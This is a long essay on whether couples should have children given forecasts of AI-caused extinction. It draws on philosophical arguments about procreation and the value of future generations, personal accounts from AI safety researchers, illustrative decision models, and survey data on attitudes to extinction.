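Philosophers also disagree about whether the asymmetry is consistent. If a miserable life makes the world worse, it is hard to see why a happy one doesn't make it better. Roberts answers that a miserable child who is created exists to suffer the loss, while a happy child who is never created does not.

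David Benatar, a South African philosopher, builds a much more radical conclusion on a similar idea. He argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. The argument compares two situations:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad because nobody is deprived of it |

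He argues that never existing has a real advantage in the first row because it avoids something bad, while existing has no real advantage in the second row because the missing pleasure is no loss to anyone. He concludes that any life containing any pain is worse for the person than never existing.

Benatar's argument implies that the couple should not have the child, but also that they shouldn't have had one in 1990 or any other year. The danger from AI might make the harm greater, since Benatar also regards death as bad for the person who dies, but on his view the birth would be wrong even without that danger. Someone who would gladly have had children if not for AI can't accept his conclusion without also accepting that having them would have been wrong.

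Critics mostly attack the right-hand column. If the absence of pain is good even though nobody benefits, it seems the absence of pleasure should be bad even though nobody suffers. If it matters that nobody is there, it should matter in both rows. Benatar replies that his table explains attitudes people already hold, such as their lack of grief for the happy people who might have lived on Mars. But those attitudes also fit the view that existence can't be meaningfully compared with nonexistence, which doesn't lead to his conclusion.

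### Taking a risk with someone else's life

Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher of law, argues from consent and does not need to claim that life is bad on the whole. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* (2012) reconstructs her argument, which begins with a distinction between saving people from harm and giving them benefits. A rescuer may break a drowning man's arm to pull him out of the water, because drowning is worse, but it generally isn't acceptable to break someone's arm without consent to give him something nice.

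Shiffrin imagines a rich man who can give away his money only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon. One of them breaks the arm of a man below. The injured man may be better off overall with the gold, but Shiffrin thinks he is still entitled to damages. She compares having a child to dropping the gold rather than to a rescue, because someone who is never conceived is not in any trouble that the parents could save them from. Parents give their child benefits, but they also impose burdens the child has not agreed to.

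Death at ten is a grave burden by Shiffrin's definition, which treats harm roughly as a gap between what a person wills and what their circumstances allow. A ten-year-old who wants to become a vet and dies has suffered one of the largest possible gaps. But Shiffrin says that all procreation involves serious burdens and risks, and she draws a conclusion about what parents owe their children that does not rule out having them. The risk from AI therefore adds to what every parent already owes. However, a child who has died cannot be compensated, and in a general extinction nobody would be left to provide compensation.

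The MIT notes raise several objections. Dropping gold bricks on people might kill them, so it may seem wrong because it is reckless, not because it lacks consent. A drowning man would presumably agree to the broken arm if asked, and most people might similarly agree to be born. Shiffrin answers that the value of a benefit is more personal than the value of avoiding a harm, so guesses about consent are less reliable when only benefits are at stake. The notes add that a reader may be more confident that ordinary parents owe no damages than that the argument's premises are true. The guess about consent matters most for the test case, because it is easy to believe that people would agree to a normal life with normal dangers, but much harder to say what they would agree to if half of them were going to die at ten.

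Rivka Weinberg offers the closest thing to a rule for that situation. In *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2016), she describes procreation as a risk that parents impose on a child for their own benefit, and asks when they may do so. According to Jensen's review of the book, she sets two conditions. The parents must want and intend to raise, love and nurture the child. The risk must also be one that it would not be irrational for them to accept as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for being allowed to impose it on their children.

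The couple meet the first condition if they want a child to love. To apply the second, they must imagine that they are yet to be born and are choosing the rule their own parents must follow. A permissive rule gives them an even chance of dying at ten and, if they survive, lets them have children who face the same risk. A strict rule spares them that risk but forbids them to have children who would face it. Because Weinberg stipulates that they will exist under either rule, her test compares a short life with a safer one rather than with no life at all, which makes it much stricter than Wise's argument. Very few people would accept an even chance of dying at ten in exchange for permission to become parents, so the test case seems to fail.

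Her examples support the same conclusion. She rules out having children when there is a serious risk of passing on Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood, or Huntington's disease, which usually begins in middle age. If both parents carry the gene for Tay-Sachs, each child has a one in four risk of the disease, half the risk in the test case. But these diseases also cause suffering, whereas the child in the test case has a happy childhood.

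Weinberg is more lenient about poverty than about disease. She thinks it is probably permissible for poor parents to have one or two children, though not six, because the relationship is so valuable to people who are poor themselves. A risk from AI affects everybody, just as poverty would affect every child those parents could have. A strict rule would therefore prevent anyone from having children until the danger passed, a far greater sacrifice than two carriers of one gene make by refraining. This might justify accepting more risk than Weinberg allows for a disease, but it is hard to see how it could justify a 50% risk.

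Weinberg's test gives no clear answer for a 10% risk. Jensen complains that she never explains why a 25% risk should be unacceptable and a 5% risk acceptable, and that her principles don't help draw the line. Weinberg told Quartz that her theory "errs on the side of permissibility", because reasonable people disagree about which risks are reasonable. Since the condition excludes only risks that would be irrational to accept, a couple who think a 10% chance of an early death is worth accepting for the chance to be parents can probably say they meet it, though another couple could rationally refuse the same risk.

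### The age at which the child would die

Whether ten is a particularly bad age to die depends on why death is bad. On the simplest account, death is bad because it takes away the good life a person would have had. Under this view, if people would otherwise live to 80, death is worst for a newborn and becomes slightly less bad with each birthday.

McMahan disagrees, arguing in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that the loss matters less when the one who dies has only weak psychological ties to the person who would have lived those years. A newborn has no plans and almost no memories to carry forward, while a ten-year-old has friends, ambitions and a sense of growing up. If we multiply the years lost by an invented weight for the strength of these ties, a newborn who loses 80 years at a weight of 0.1 suffers a loss of 8, a ten-year-old who loses 70 years at 0.8 a loss of 56, and a 60-year-old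 who loses 20 years at 1 a loss of 20. With numbers like these, the child in the test case dies at close to the worst possible age.

Many people find the low figure for infants hard to accept, and bereaved parents may find it offensive. McMahan's account is also narrower than the couple's question. It ranks how bad deaths are, but leaves out the ten years of life that a child who dies at ten has had and an infant has not. A couple who tried only to make their child's possible death less bad would have to prefer that the catastrophe come in the first month. The couple therefore has to consider the good of the life as well as the badness of the death. For someone who shares Wise's view, the happy years that give a ten-year-old so much to lose also made the life worth starting.

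### What a child might hold against its parents

In an online discussion among people worried about AI, a self-described antinatalist raised an objection that the philosophical cases tend to leave out. The commenter thought a child would feel like the victim of a cruel joke if it found out that its parents had it without expecting it ever to learn to drive, have a first kiss or try alcohol. Nobody sets out to have a child knowing that it will die of cancer at ten. Parents in the past knew that they might lose a child, but they assumed that their children would generally grow up and have families.

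One person replied bluntly that they would still want their parents to have created them, even if their parents had known they would die at ten. Another doubted that the comparison with cancer was fair, because a child who dies of cancer at ten has classmates who grow up, while in an extinction everyone dies at about the same time and no child gets less than the others. The same person observed that many children are angry with adults about the state of the world, but mostly not with their parents for having had them. In a related discussion, the parent of a toddler rejected the suggestion that a happy childhood depends on hope for the future. As a child, that parent had been happy because of things like books and games, without thinking about the future. Another parent wrote that if a child were certain to die in five years, that would be sad but would not cancel the value of the child's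 happiness now.

The point about classmates is only partly convincing. Dying together removes the unfairness of being singled out, which is part of what makes a child's cancer so cruel, but the child still loses seventy years. The person who said they would have accepted death at ten has presumably lived longer than that, so their answer has the same weakness as the gratitude of Cold War children.

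The objection is strongest against parents who are nearly certain that their child will die. Parents who put the risk at 10% can honestly say they expect their child to learn to drive. Parents in the test case can say only that they hoped for it and thought the years before would be good in any event. The child might or might not accept that, but neither its anger nor its gladness would show whether the parents had done right. But if Wasserman is correct that parents owe a child serious thought about what it may face, a child whose parents never considered the danger would have a better complaint than one whose parents considered it and decided to go ahead.

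## Work, age and waiting: the parents' side of the decision

A couple who decide that having a child would be fair to the child still have to consider how it would affect their own lives. A baby takes time and sleep, and some of the people most worried about AI want to spend that time trying to prevent a catastrophe. Others would rather wait until the danger is clearer, but they would then be older when they had children.

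### People who have explained their choices

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns and later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end with AI wiping out humanity. He wrote in an online discussion that he had no second child because he had come to expect advanced AI sooner. He had once put the chance of its arrival by 2040 at 30%, then raised it to 70% or more, and had since come to expect it even sooner. He didn't think there was a clear answer for everyone. He said it depended largely on whether a person was working to reduce the risk and whether a child would seriously interfere with that work, as he thought one would in his case.

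David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, has worried about the risk for more than 15 years. In 2023 he initiated a one-sentence statement on extinction that prominent researchers signed, and he has since founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to warn the public. Vesti.bg reports that he has no children partly because he fears that people will lose control of AI. This fear is broader than Kokotajlo's worry about time because it includes futures in which a child survives but people no longer run the world.

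Others with similar beliefs chose differently. One person who had spent about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic forecasters, was having a child that year and offered this as proof of sincerity. A parent of four said that AI risk wouldn't be a reason to decide against children, but hadn't considered AI when having them, so the remark is a guess about a hypothetical choice.

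In *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), Jurkovic describes looking at his only pair of winter boots and thinking he would probably never buy another. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like the present one and now expects he won't. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years.

One critic replied that he very probably could have a family, so he should say he doesn't want one. She put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at about 5%, for a combined chance of 0.05%. His figure is more than a thousand times higher. Another reader defended his wording, saying that a couple whose genes would probably kill any child by the age of three can reasonably say they can't have children.

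The critic's 1% now looks hard to defend. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, the more cautious of the two researchers, gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI abilities will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. But the critic's other point holds at moderate levels of risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe during a childhood at 30% should still think they will probably raise the child to adulthood.

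All these people volunteered their stories, mostly in a small online community that thinks about AI far more than the public does. Their accounts show which reasons people give, but not how common each choice is. They also may not show what caused the choices. One participant who had seen dozens of these discussions thought people do what they were going to do anyway and find reasons afterward.

### Time taken from work on the risk

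Kokotajlo's reason sounds as if it concerns his family's safety, but the numbers suggest that it mostly concerns everyone else's. Jurkovic counts a few hundred AI safety researchers in the world. Suppose there are 500, that together they lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points, and that a child costs one of them a quarter of his contribution. (Apart from the rough headcount, these figures are invented.) The risk then rises by

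5 ÷ 500 × ¼ = 0.0025 percentage points,

or one chance in 40,000. For a child who would otherwise live 80 years, that is an expected loss of less than a day. Spread over eight billion people, it is 200,000 expected deaths.

So a researcher who cares only about his own family has almost no reason to stay childless for the sake of the work, while one who counts strangers equally has a very strong reason if the numbers are roughly right. But by the same reasoning, he would have to give up nearly everything else too. As one person objected, going to the gym and watching television also take time from preventing a catastrophe, and someone who allows himself those things has already decided not to spend every hour on the work. A child takes many more hours than the gym, so having one would still reduce the time available for work. The fair comparison, though, is with how the researcher would actually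 spend those hours, and he wouldn't spend all of them working.

Money also affects how severe the conflict between work and parenthood is. One of Jurkovic's readers had no family because they were busy and couldn't afford much childcare, but would have strongly considered having one with a million dollars. Someone else suggested that people who can't do the research could babysit for those who can.

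People who think of AI as an emergency sometimes put the rest of life on hold. The usual reply is that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency lasts. A student can skip a night's sleep to finish an essay, but nobody can go without sleep for ten years, and a researcher who gives up everything except work may be doing poor work by the fifth year. This is a good argument for making time for rest and friends. It is a weaker argument for having a baby, because babies disrupt their parents' sleep and many people work well for decades without children. For anyone who expects the decisive period to be short, the same reasoning supports giving up more for a while.

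*The case for having children sooner*, a post written for people who choose their work by how much good it does, proposes that many of them who want children should consider having them earlier than they otherwise would. Whether this suits someone working on AI depends on when their work will matter most. If the critical years are 2030 to 2035, a baby born in 2027 will be at school for most of them. If Coxon's former colleagues are right that the next year or two are crucial, a baby born in 2027 will arrive just when the parent's work matters most.

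These arguments don't help most worried couples, because a nurse or an accountant wouldn't make AI any safer by staying childless. A reader of one such debate complained that the participants treated children as one of a parent's goals, to be weighed against saving humanity, and had little to offer people who expect AGI within about eight years and can't influence it.

### Hard years first, or joy from the start

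Parents often describe the first years with a child as the hardest. If the rewards come later, a catastrophe could mean that parents do the hardest work and miss most of the rewards. One commenter argued that new parents can tolerate exhaustion because it ends after one to three years, so someone who thinks disaster is quite likely within two years has good reason not to spend that time pregnant or caring for an infant.

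A simple model shows how near the danger must be for this to matter. Let s be the chance of getting through each year without a catastrophe. Suppose that each of the first three years is c times as bad for the parents as every later year is good. The expected total is

−c(1 + s + s²) + (s³ + s⁴ + s⁵ + …),

which is zero when s³ = c ÷ (1 + c). If an early year is exactly as bad as a later one is good, the parents come out ahead unless the chance of getting through the first three years is below 50%, which takes an annual hazard of about 21%. If the early years are three times as bad as the later ones are good, a hazard of about 9% is enough.

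Few forecasts reach those levels. An even chance of extinction over 20 years, close to the estimate in Jurkovic's essay, comes to about 3.4% a year. In the discussion below the essay, he put the chance of doom in the next two years at under 20%, which could mean as much as 10.6% a year. At that rate, a parent who finds the early years miserable would lose out. For someone with Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% in a decade, the hard early years are a poor reason to stay childless.

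Some parents say the early years of raising a child involve no loss that later years must make up. One had assumed, before having children, that a child wouldn't be worth having if the world were going to end within a few years. A month after the first baby was born, that parent suddenly felt, very deeply, that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. Another parent, of a two-year-old boy, said much the same about their two years together. For parents like these, the early loss, c, is zero or less, so no forecast of when the world will end can make the early years a net loss.

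These reports call for some caution because, as another participant pointed out, people who regret having children face a heavy stigma and few will say so in public. The same participant had relatives who found the first years with their first child the most stressful of their lives. Still, the parent who changed their mind is better evidence than most, because the change went against their earlier view. A couple can't be sure they would feel the same, but they may be underestimating how soon a child would make them happy.

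Loving a child also makes the forecast more painful. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, a parent finds the idea of a century's changes in a single year terrifying, but finds the thought that their son might not reach adulthood far worse. One of Jurkovic's readers expected to hate feeling helpless to protect a baby from a hostile superintelligence while having less time to do anything about it. Parents feel this distress from the day they take the forecast seriously, even if the catastrophe never comes.

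Not having children doesn't remove the fear entirely, since people still have partners, parents and friends to lose. Many parents keep the fear in the background most of the time. Liz Black, a writer whose son was three and a half in September 2026, told CNN, in a report carried by Vesti.bg, that the danger had become a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind. Before having him, she had worried about climate change but not about superintelligence. She finally decided to have a child because of a line she found in her mother's writing after her mother died, which said that life was worth repeating.

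### If the forecast is wrong

A childless couple who expected a catastrophe by 2035 could find themselves at 50 in a fairly normal world. Someone put this case to a worried would-be parent and said they had forgotten to ask themselves how they would feel if they gave up having children and nothing happened. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise says she doesn't want to be a crackpot who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal future, and she recalls the many religious groups who wrongly believed the world was about to end.

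People who want children but forgo them because of AI risk could feel the loss for forty years if the catastrophe never comes. Parents who have a child and then face extinction might feel terrible regret, but not for long. How long regret lasts isn't all that matters, and some childless people are content. But for a couple who badly want children, a false alarm is probably the more likely disappointment, unless they think extinction during the child's childhood is more likely than not.

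One essay on an effective altruism forum argues more broadly for leaving life plans mostly unchanged. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe this century, which Ord thinks could be off by a factor of three either way. The essay divides this by five, to 2%, on the grounds that long-range forecasts are very unreliable. It puts an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about 1% and of dying from an opioid overdose at about 1.5%. Parents know that children die in these ways, yet hardly anyone stays childless for that reason.

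The comparison is sensible if the risk is about 2%. But as one reader noticed, this is an argument that the risk is low, and it doesn't help someone who has thought about it and still believes the risk is 30%. Dividing by five is also a strange response to uncertainty, because Ord's range extends both above and below his estimate, and if forecasters are often badly wrong, some of their estimates will be too low.

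The period covered by the estimates has also changed, from a century for Ord's 10% to a decade for Hubinger's similar figure, which Axios reported. Applying the essay's discount, which divides the estimate by five, still gives about 2%, but the yearly risk is about ten times what the essay assumed. By the earlier arithmetic, that would shorten a newborn's expected life by about a year and a half. Few couples who want a child would decide against having one for that reason. The essay's advice therefore still holds under the newer estimate if the reader accepts the discount, which is the least supported part of the argument.

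### A couple of 33 who wait three years

Putting off the decision can lower a couple's chance of having children. A woman's fertility usually falls gradually from her early thirties and faster from her late thirties, and the risk of miscarriage rises. Men's fertility declines too, though more slowly. For example, a couple who are both 33 at the end of 2026 might have a 90% chance of eventually having a child if they start trying then, and an 80% chance if they wait until the end of 2029, when they are 36. (These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and a doctor who has examined the couple could give better ones.) Waiting is riskier if they want two children, because they would start trying for the second at 38 or 39 instead of 35 or 36.

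What they get in return is information, which is worth something only if it could change their decision. Suppose that they see a 10% chance of a catastrophe during the childhood, and would want the child only if there is none. Count having a child in a safe world as a gain of 1, and having one who then faces the catastrophe as a loss of b. Trying now is worth

0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1b).

If three years of waiting were certain to reveal which world they live in, they would have a child only in the safe one, and waiting would be worth

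0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Waiting is then better if b is more than 1, meaning that they would lose more by having a child who faces the catastrophe than they would gain by having one in a safe world. The next table shows how large b must be for waiting to be better if they might learn nothing and would then try for a child at 36 anyway.

| Chance that three years reveal the truth | b must exceed, if the risk is 10% | b must exceed, if the risk is 30% |
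|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 4 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| 1 in 10 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

Waiting makes more sense for people who think the risk of extinction is large and expect to learn a lot more about it while they wait. For the parent who was glad of the baby after a month, even a child who faced the catastrophe would have been worth having, so nothing that parent could learn about extinction would be a reason to wait.

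Following the experts might not help the couple learn much by the end of 2029. The first version of *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the year when AI might write software fully autonomously. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected this in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that 2027 had only ever been a central estimate. By late November 2026, Patel reports, he expected superintelligence in 2027, which would have alarmed a couple who had relied on his forecasts and felt reassured in January.

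The couple should learn more from events than from forecasts. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the AI breakthrough before 2029 at more than 50%, Erdil puts it at about 20%, and the couple's three years run past that date. If they start out trusting both men equally, and we treat Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, a breakthrough before 2029 should raise their trust in his view to 71% (0.5 ÷ 0.7). If there is none, their trust in it should fall to 38% (0.5 ÷ 1.3). Either result should change their minds but leave them with plenty of doubt.

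It also covers only when such systems might arrive, not whether they would treat people well. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed on that too, specifically on how much comfort to take from the fact that present AIs mostly seem pretty nice. If superintelligence arrived and a year or two passed without disaster, the couple would have learned something valuable. But the average of the two forecasts gives a 65% chance that the breakthrough won't have come by 2029. The couple would then be 36, with somewhat longer timelines, and would still face the same decision.

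Waiting can also shorten the life that the parents are worried about. If a catastrophe killed everyone at the end of 2040, a child born at the end of 2027 would live for 13 years, and one born three years later would live for ten. A couple who think a short, happy childhood is worth having should prefer the earlier birth, which would also give them three more years as parents.

Egg freezing reduces the risk of waiting but doesn't remove it. Eggs frozen at 33 keep the quality they had at that age, but the woman has to have hormone injections and a minor operation, and some eggs don't survive thawing or never lead to a birth. If freezing raised the couple's chance at 36 from 80% to 85%, then in the top row of the 10% column, b would need to exceed only 0.5 instead of 1. Freezing would probably help them more if they expected to wait until 40.

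Some people would wait until after superintelligence arrives to have children, arguing that if it goes well, medicine will let people become parents much later in life. One of Jurkovic's readers looks forward to becoming a parent once the world is safe. Jurkovic is less hopeful. He thinks a simulation could give him the family life he wanted, but he dislikes the idea of raising children who aren't conscious and thinks it would be wrong to confine conscious ones to a world worse than the real one. Another reader asked why he couldn't raise real children if superintelligence goes well.

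A couple who wait to have children lose little if AI transforms medicine by 2035, and if everyone has died, there is no later family to lose. The weakness of waiting is that if neither happens, the couple reach their mid-forties with ordinary medicine and no child. They could still try donor eggs or adoption, but both can be slow and expensive, and neither is certain to succeed. Couples who choose to wait would do well to agree beforehand on what news would change their minds and at what age they will stop waiting.

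## Why the end of descendants matters to people alive now

A couple who decide against having children can still expect other people's children to outlive them, but not if humanity goes extinct. If AI killed everyone, the most obvious loss would be the lives cut short. There would also be no future generations, though it is less obvious why that should matter to people alive now, since none of them would be there to notice.

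Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gives the best-known answer in his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). Scheffler, who doesn't believe that anyone survives death, uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after we die, which most of us take for granted.

### Thirty days after one's own death

Scheffler asks his audience to imagine a "doomsday scenario" in which they live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid destroys the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks people would be dismayed, because to value something is normally to want it to last. Few would try to work out whether the end of all joy outweighs the end of all torture. Few would say that it didn't matter because they wouldn't be around, so they must care about some things that they will never experience.

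He also thinks that they would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher would have less reason to carry on, since a cure may be decades away and would then help people only briefly. People already work on cancer knowing that they may die before anyone finds the cure, and it doesn't discourage them, so the loss of interest can't be explained just by their not reaching the goal themselves. Their work can still matter after they die, as long as other people are alive to continue it and benefit from it.

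Scheffler doubts that people would be as eager to have children if those children would die no later than thirty days after their parents. If a woman has a daughter at 30 and dies at 80, the daughter could live to 50. Julia Wise thinks that even five or ten more happy years would be very worthwhile for her children, and fifty is far more. So if Scheffler is right, the length of the child's life can't be the only thing that would put people off. They might also mind that any grandchildren would die at about 20, and that nothing the daughter built or taught would outlast her.

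Part of the horror of the scenario is that it kills everyone we love. Scheffler points out that even in ordinary life, few of us hope to outlive all our friends and family. One reason is selfish, since dying first spares us the grief. Another is that people who remember us make the future seem less alien, "more like a party one had to leave early". Children help with this, but so can friends, or a nation or tradition that we expect to continue.

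### When no one dies early

Scheffler uses P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men* to separate concern for humanity from grief for loved ones. In the novel, no birth has been recorded for more than 25 years. The youngest generation will be the last, but everyone can live a normal lifespan, so nobody loses a child or a friend early. Nobody can grieve for particular future people either, because those people will never exist. If this infertility scenario still appalls us, the reason must be something else, such as attachment to a group that will die out or concern that humanity itself will end.

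In the novel, most people sink into apathy. Even sex loses its appeal, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in case fertility returns. People lavish attention on dolls and pets. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details. His afterlife conjecture is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. But he thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a great deal.

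Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and the world doesn't treat this as a crisis. For people already living, the infertility scenario adds only that strangers who don't yet exist never will. If the conjecture is true, Scheffler concludes, the survival of humanity matters more to us in this one respect than our own. His point is that people depend on later generations to keep their own lives feeling worthwhile, much more than they realize, not that they are secretly selfless.

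A simpler and more selfish explanation is that the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler answers it by imagining robot carers, and says he finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. This is a fair test only if the robots replace everything the young do for the old, including keeping them company. Anyone who would still be appalled in that case is worried about more than their own comfort.

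He also says he would not hesitate to die sooner if the alternative were living longer as the only human on earth. This is weaker evidence, since even a thoroughly selfish person might dread the loneliness.

### Whether people would lose heart

Susan Wolf was one of four philosophers who replied to Scheffler in the 2013 book. She accepts that confidence in humanity's continuation plays an "enormous" part in how we understand the value of our activities, according to the reading notes *Wolf, Susan* (2014). But she doesn't think losing it should lead to despair. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* reports her view that news of humanity's end would be disorienting at first, but that people could in time "snap out of it" and go on trying to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

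Wolf and Scheffler disagree about Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were to come soon after his natural death. Wolf thinks Alvy would still have plenty of time to do something useful with what he learned.

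Scheffler leaves some room for Wolf's view, because he separates the claim that people would lose confidence in their activities from the claim that they would be right to. He thinks the cancer researcher would be right to lose confidence, but he is less certain about intellectual work such as history or philosophy. Wolf's position is most convincing for activities with immediate benefits, like teaching a child to swim. It is harder to see how a cancer researcher could regain confidence in work meant for patients who will never exist.

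The parent who changed their mind about having children in a doomed world did so a month after their first baby was born. They moved from the reaction Scheffler would predict to one closer to what Wolf recommends. This is only one case, and the parent didn't know that the end was coming.

Harry Frankfurt questions whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, since natural selection may have given people that wish. Scheffler's lectures contain a reasonable answer, although it concerns the desire for children. He says that an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that it isn't really love. Frankfurt's other objection, according to the reading notes, is that Scheffler's conjecture is a factual claim based on thought experiments, and data might contradict it. Scheffler can't fully answer this objection, and he admits that he is speculating.

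People who take extinction by AI seriously provide some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. Kokotajlo and Krueger responded to the danger with more work rather than apathy. But they think the catastrophe may be preventable, whereas the characters in James's novel are convinced that theirs is not. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% also still sees a 90% chance that humanity has a future. For a cancer researcher with that estimate, the expected benefit of the research falls by about a tenth, which is little reason to stop. Scheffler's scenarios concern people who are certain of the end, so they don't imply that someone with a moderate estimate should find life much less worthwhile.

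The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Scheffler and his critics ignore religion. According to much biblical teaching, the end of human life may be near, and people should still show compassion and help those in distress. This gives Wolf some support, since it suggests that people can keep their values even when they think the end may be near. But as Scheffler acknowledges, believers who expect a life after death are in a different position, because for them the end of life on earth isn't the end of everyone.

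In another lecture in the book, Scheffler argues that people also need their own lives to end to value things as they do. He concludes, in a passage quoted in Metapsychology's *Death and the Afterlife*, that our confidence in our values depends on both death and the survival of human life. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, summed up the two conditions in the title of his reply, "That I Should Die and Others Live." If Scheffler is right, an AI that let everyone now alive live forever but left no room for new people would remove both conditions. Many people who would like to live for 1,400 years will find his claim about death much harder to accept than his claim about future generations.

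In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler develops an idea from his earlier lectures. He argues that concern for later generations, usually treated as a duty that competes with our own interests, also follows from what we already love and value. On his view, people have reasons to protect the future even if they feel no such duty.

### Children, a family line and humanity

People who say they fear losing their descendants may mean their own children, a family line or humanity as a whole. The table shows how one of these can be lost while another survives.

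| What happens | Children already alive | Family line | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple's only child has no children | Lives a normal lifespan | Ends | Goes on |
| Infertility scenario | Live a normal lifespan | Ends | Ends |
| Doomsday scenario | Die thirty days after the parent | Ends | Ends |
| AI kills everyone within a few years | Die early, along with their parents | Ends | Ends |
| AI takes permanent control but people survive | May live a normal lifespan | May go on | Goes on without control of its future |

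Parents love their children as particular people, and those children's deaths would be terrible even if everyone else survived. Most parents who fear AI are probably thinking mainly of losing their own children. This explains why the thought of a son dying before adulthood can frighten a parent far more than the thought of human extinction.

A family line consists mostly of people whom nobody alive will ever meet. The biological tie to them also weakens quickly. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, and the share halves again with each generation, so after ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the average share is

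(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024,

or about 0.1%. That distant descendant could have 1,023 other ancestors of the same generation, most of them strangers to one another. People may still care about passing on a name, a farm or a faith. But over several centuries this is hard to distinguish from caring about a community. Scheffler says that for some people the survival of the clan or nation matters nearly as much as the survival of their loved ones.

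People can have hope for humanity without having descendants. Scheffler keeps children out of the center of his argument because he thinks people without them have the same need for a future they can feel part of. Extinction would ruin the cancer researcher's work whether or not the researcher had children. A childless music teacher may hope that her pupils will teach others, and extinction would end that hope too. She would be spared the fear of losing a child, but she would have no less interest in whether humanity survives.

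The distinction also affects what a couple can reasonably hope to achieve by having a baby. One birth makes almost no difference to whether humanity continues, so concern for the species gives them very little reason to have a child or to stay childless. A child would continue their family line only if humanity survives, and would also be one more person they could lose.

### How the public judges extinction

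Philosophers' guesses about how people would react can be compared with what people say in experiments. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. Then they used a comparison devised by Derek Parfit to find out whether people think it would be uniquely bad. Participants read about three outcomes:

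- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone

Most people ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as worse, and 100% dying as the worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit believed the second difference was greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future, but he expected most people to disagree.

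The researchers surveyed 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, and randomly divided each sample among different versions of the question. Each percentage is the share of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater, counting only those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
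| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Catastrophe leaves people sterile but kills no one | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| People die, but survivors' descendants eventually enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The usual answer is sensible if one counts deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Schubert and colleagues suspected that participants were thinking of the victims rather than the centuries afterward, and results from the other versions of the question mostly support this. A reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Describing a future without war, crime or depression raised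 the share much further, although participants given that version had practically been told that there was something wonderful to lose.

The sterility version, which is close to James's novel, doubled the share among the British. Among Americans the share rose from 19% to 29%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). So the evidence that people see extinction differently when nobody dies is good for Britain but only suggestive for the United States.

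Even in the British sample, a small majority thought that going from no sterility to 80% sterility was worse than going from 80% sterility to the end of humanity. This seems to count against Scheffler's conjecture but doesn't refute it. Sterilizing 80% of the world would deprive billions of people of children they might have wanted, so someone could consider that the larger loss and still be devastated by the end of humanity. Participants also compared how bad the outcomes were, whereas his conjecture is about how people would feel about their own work and pleasures if they knew the end was coming.

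The answers were very different among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) the most important cause. Of those who answered the basic version, which included no reminder or happy future, and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. The group is small and was recruited partly through an effective altruism newsletter, but the gap is large. People who devote themselves to preventing extinction may not realize that most of their listeners don't already share this judgment.

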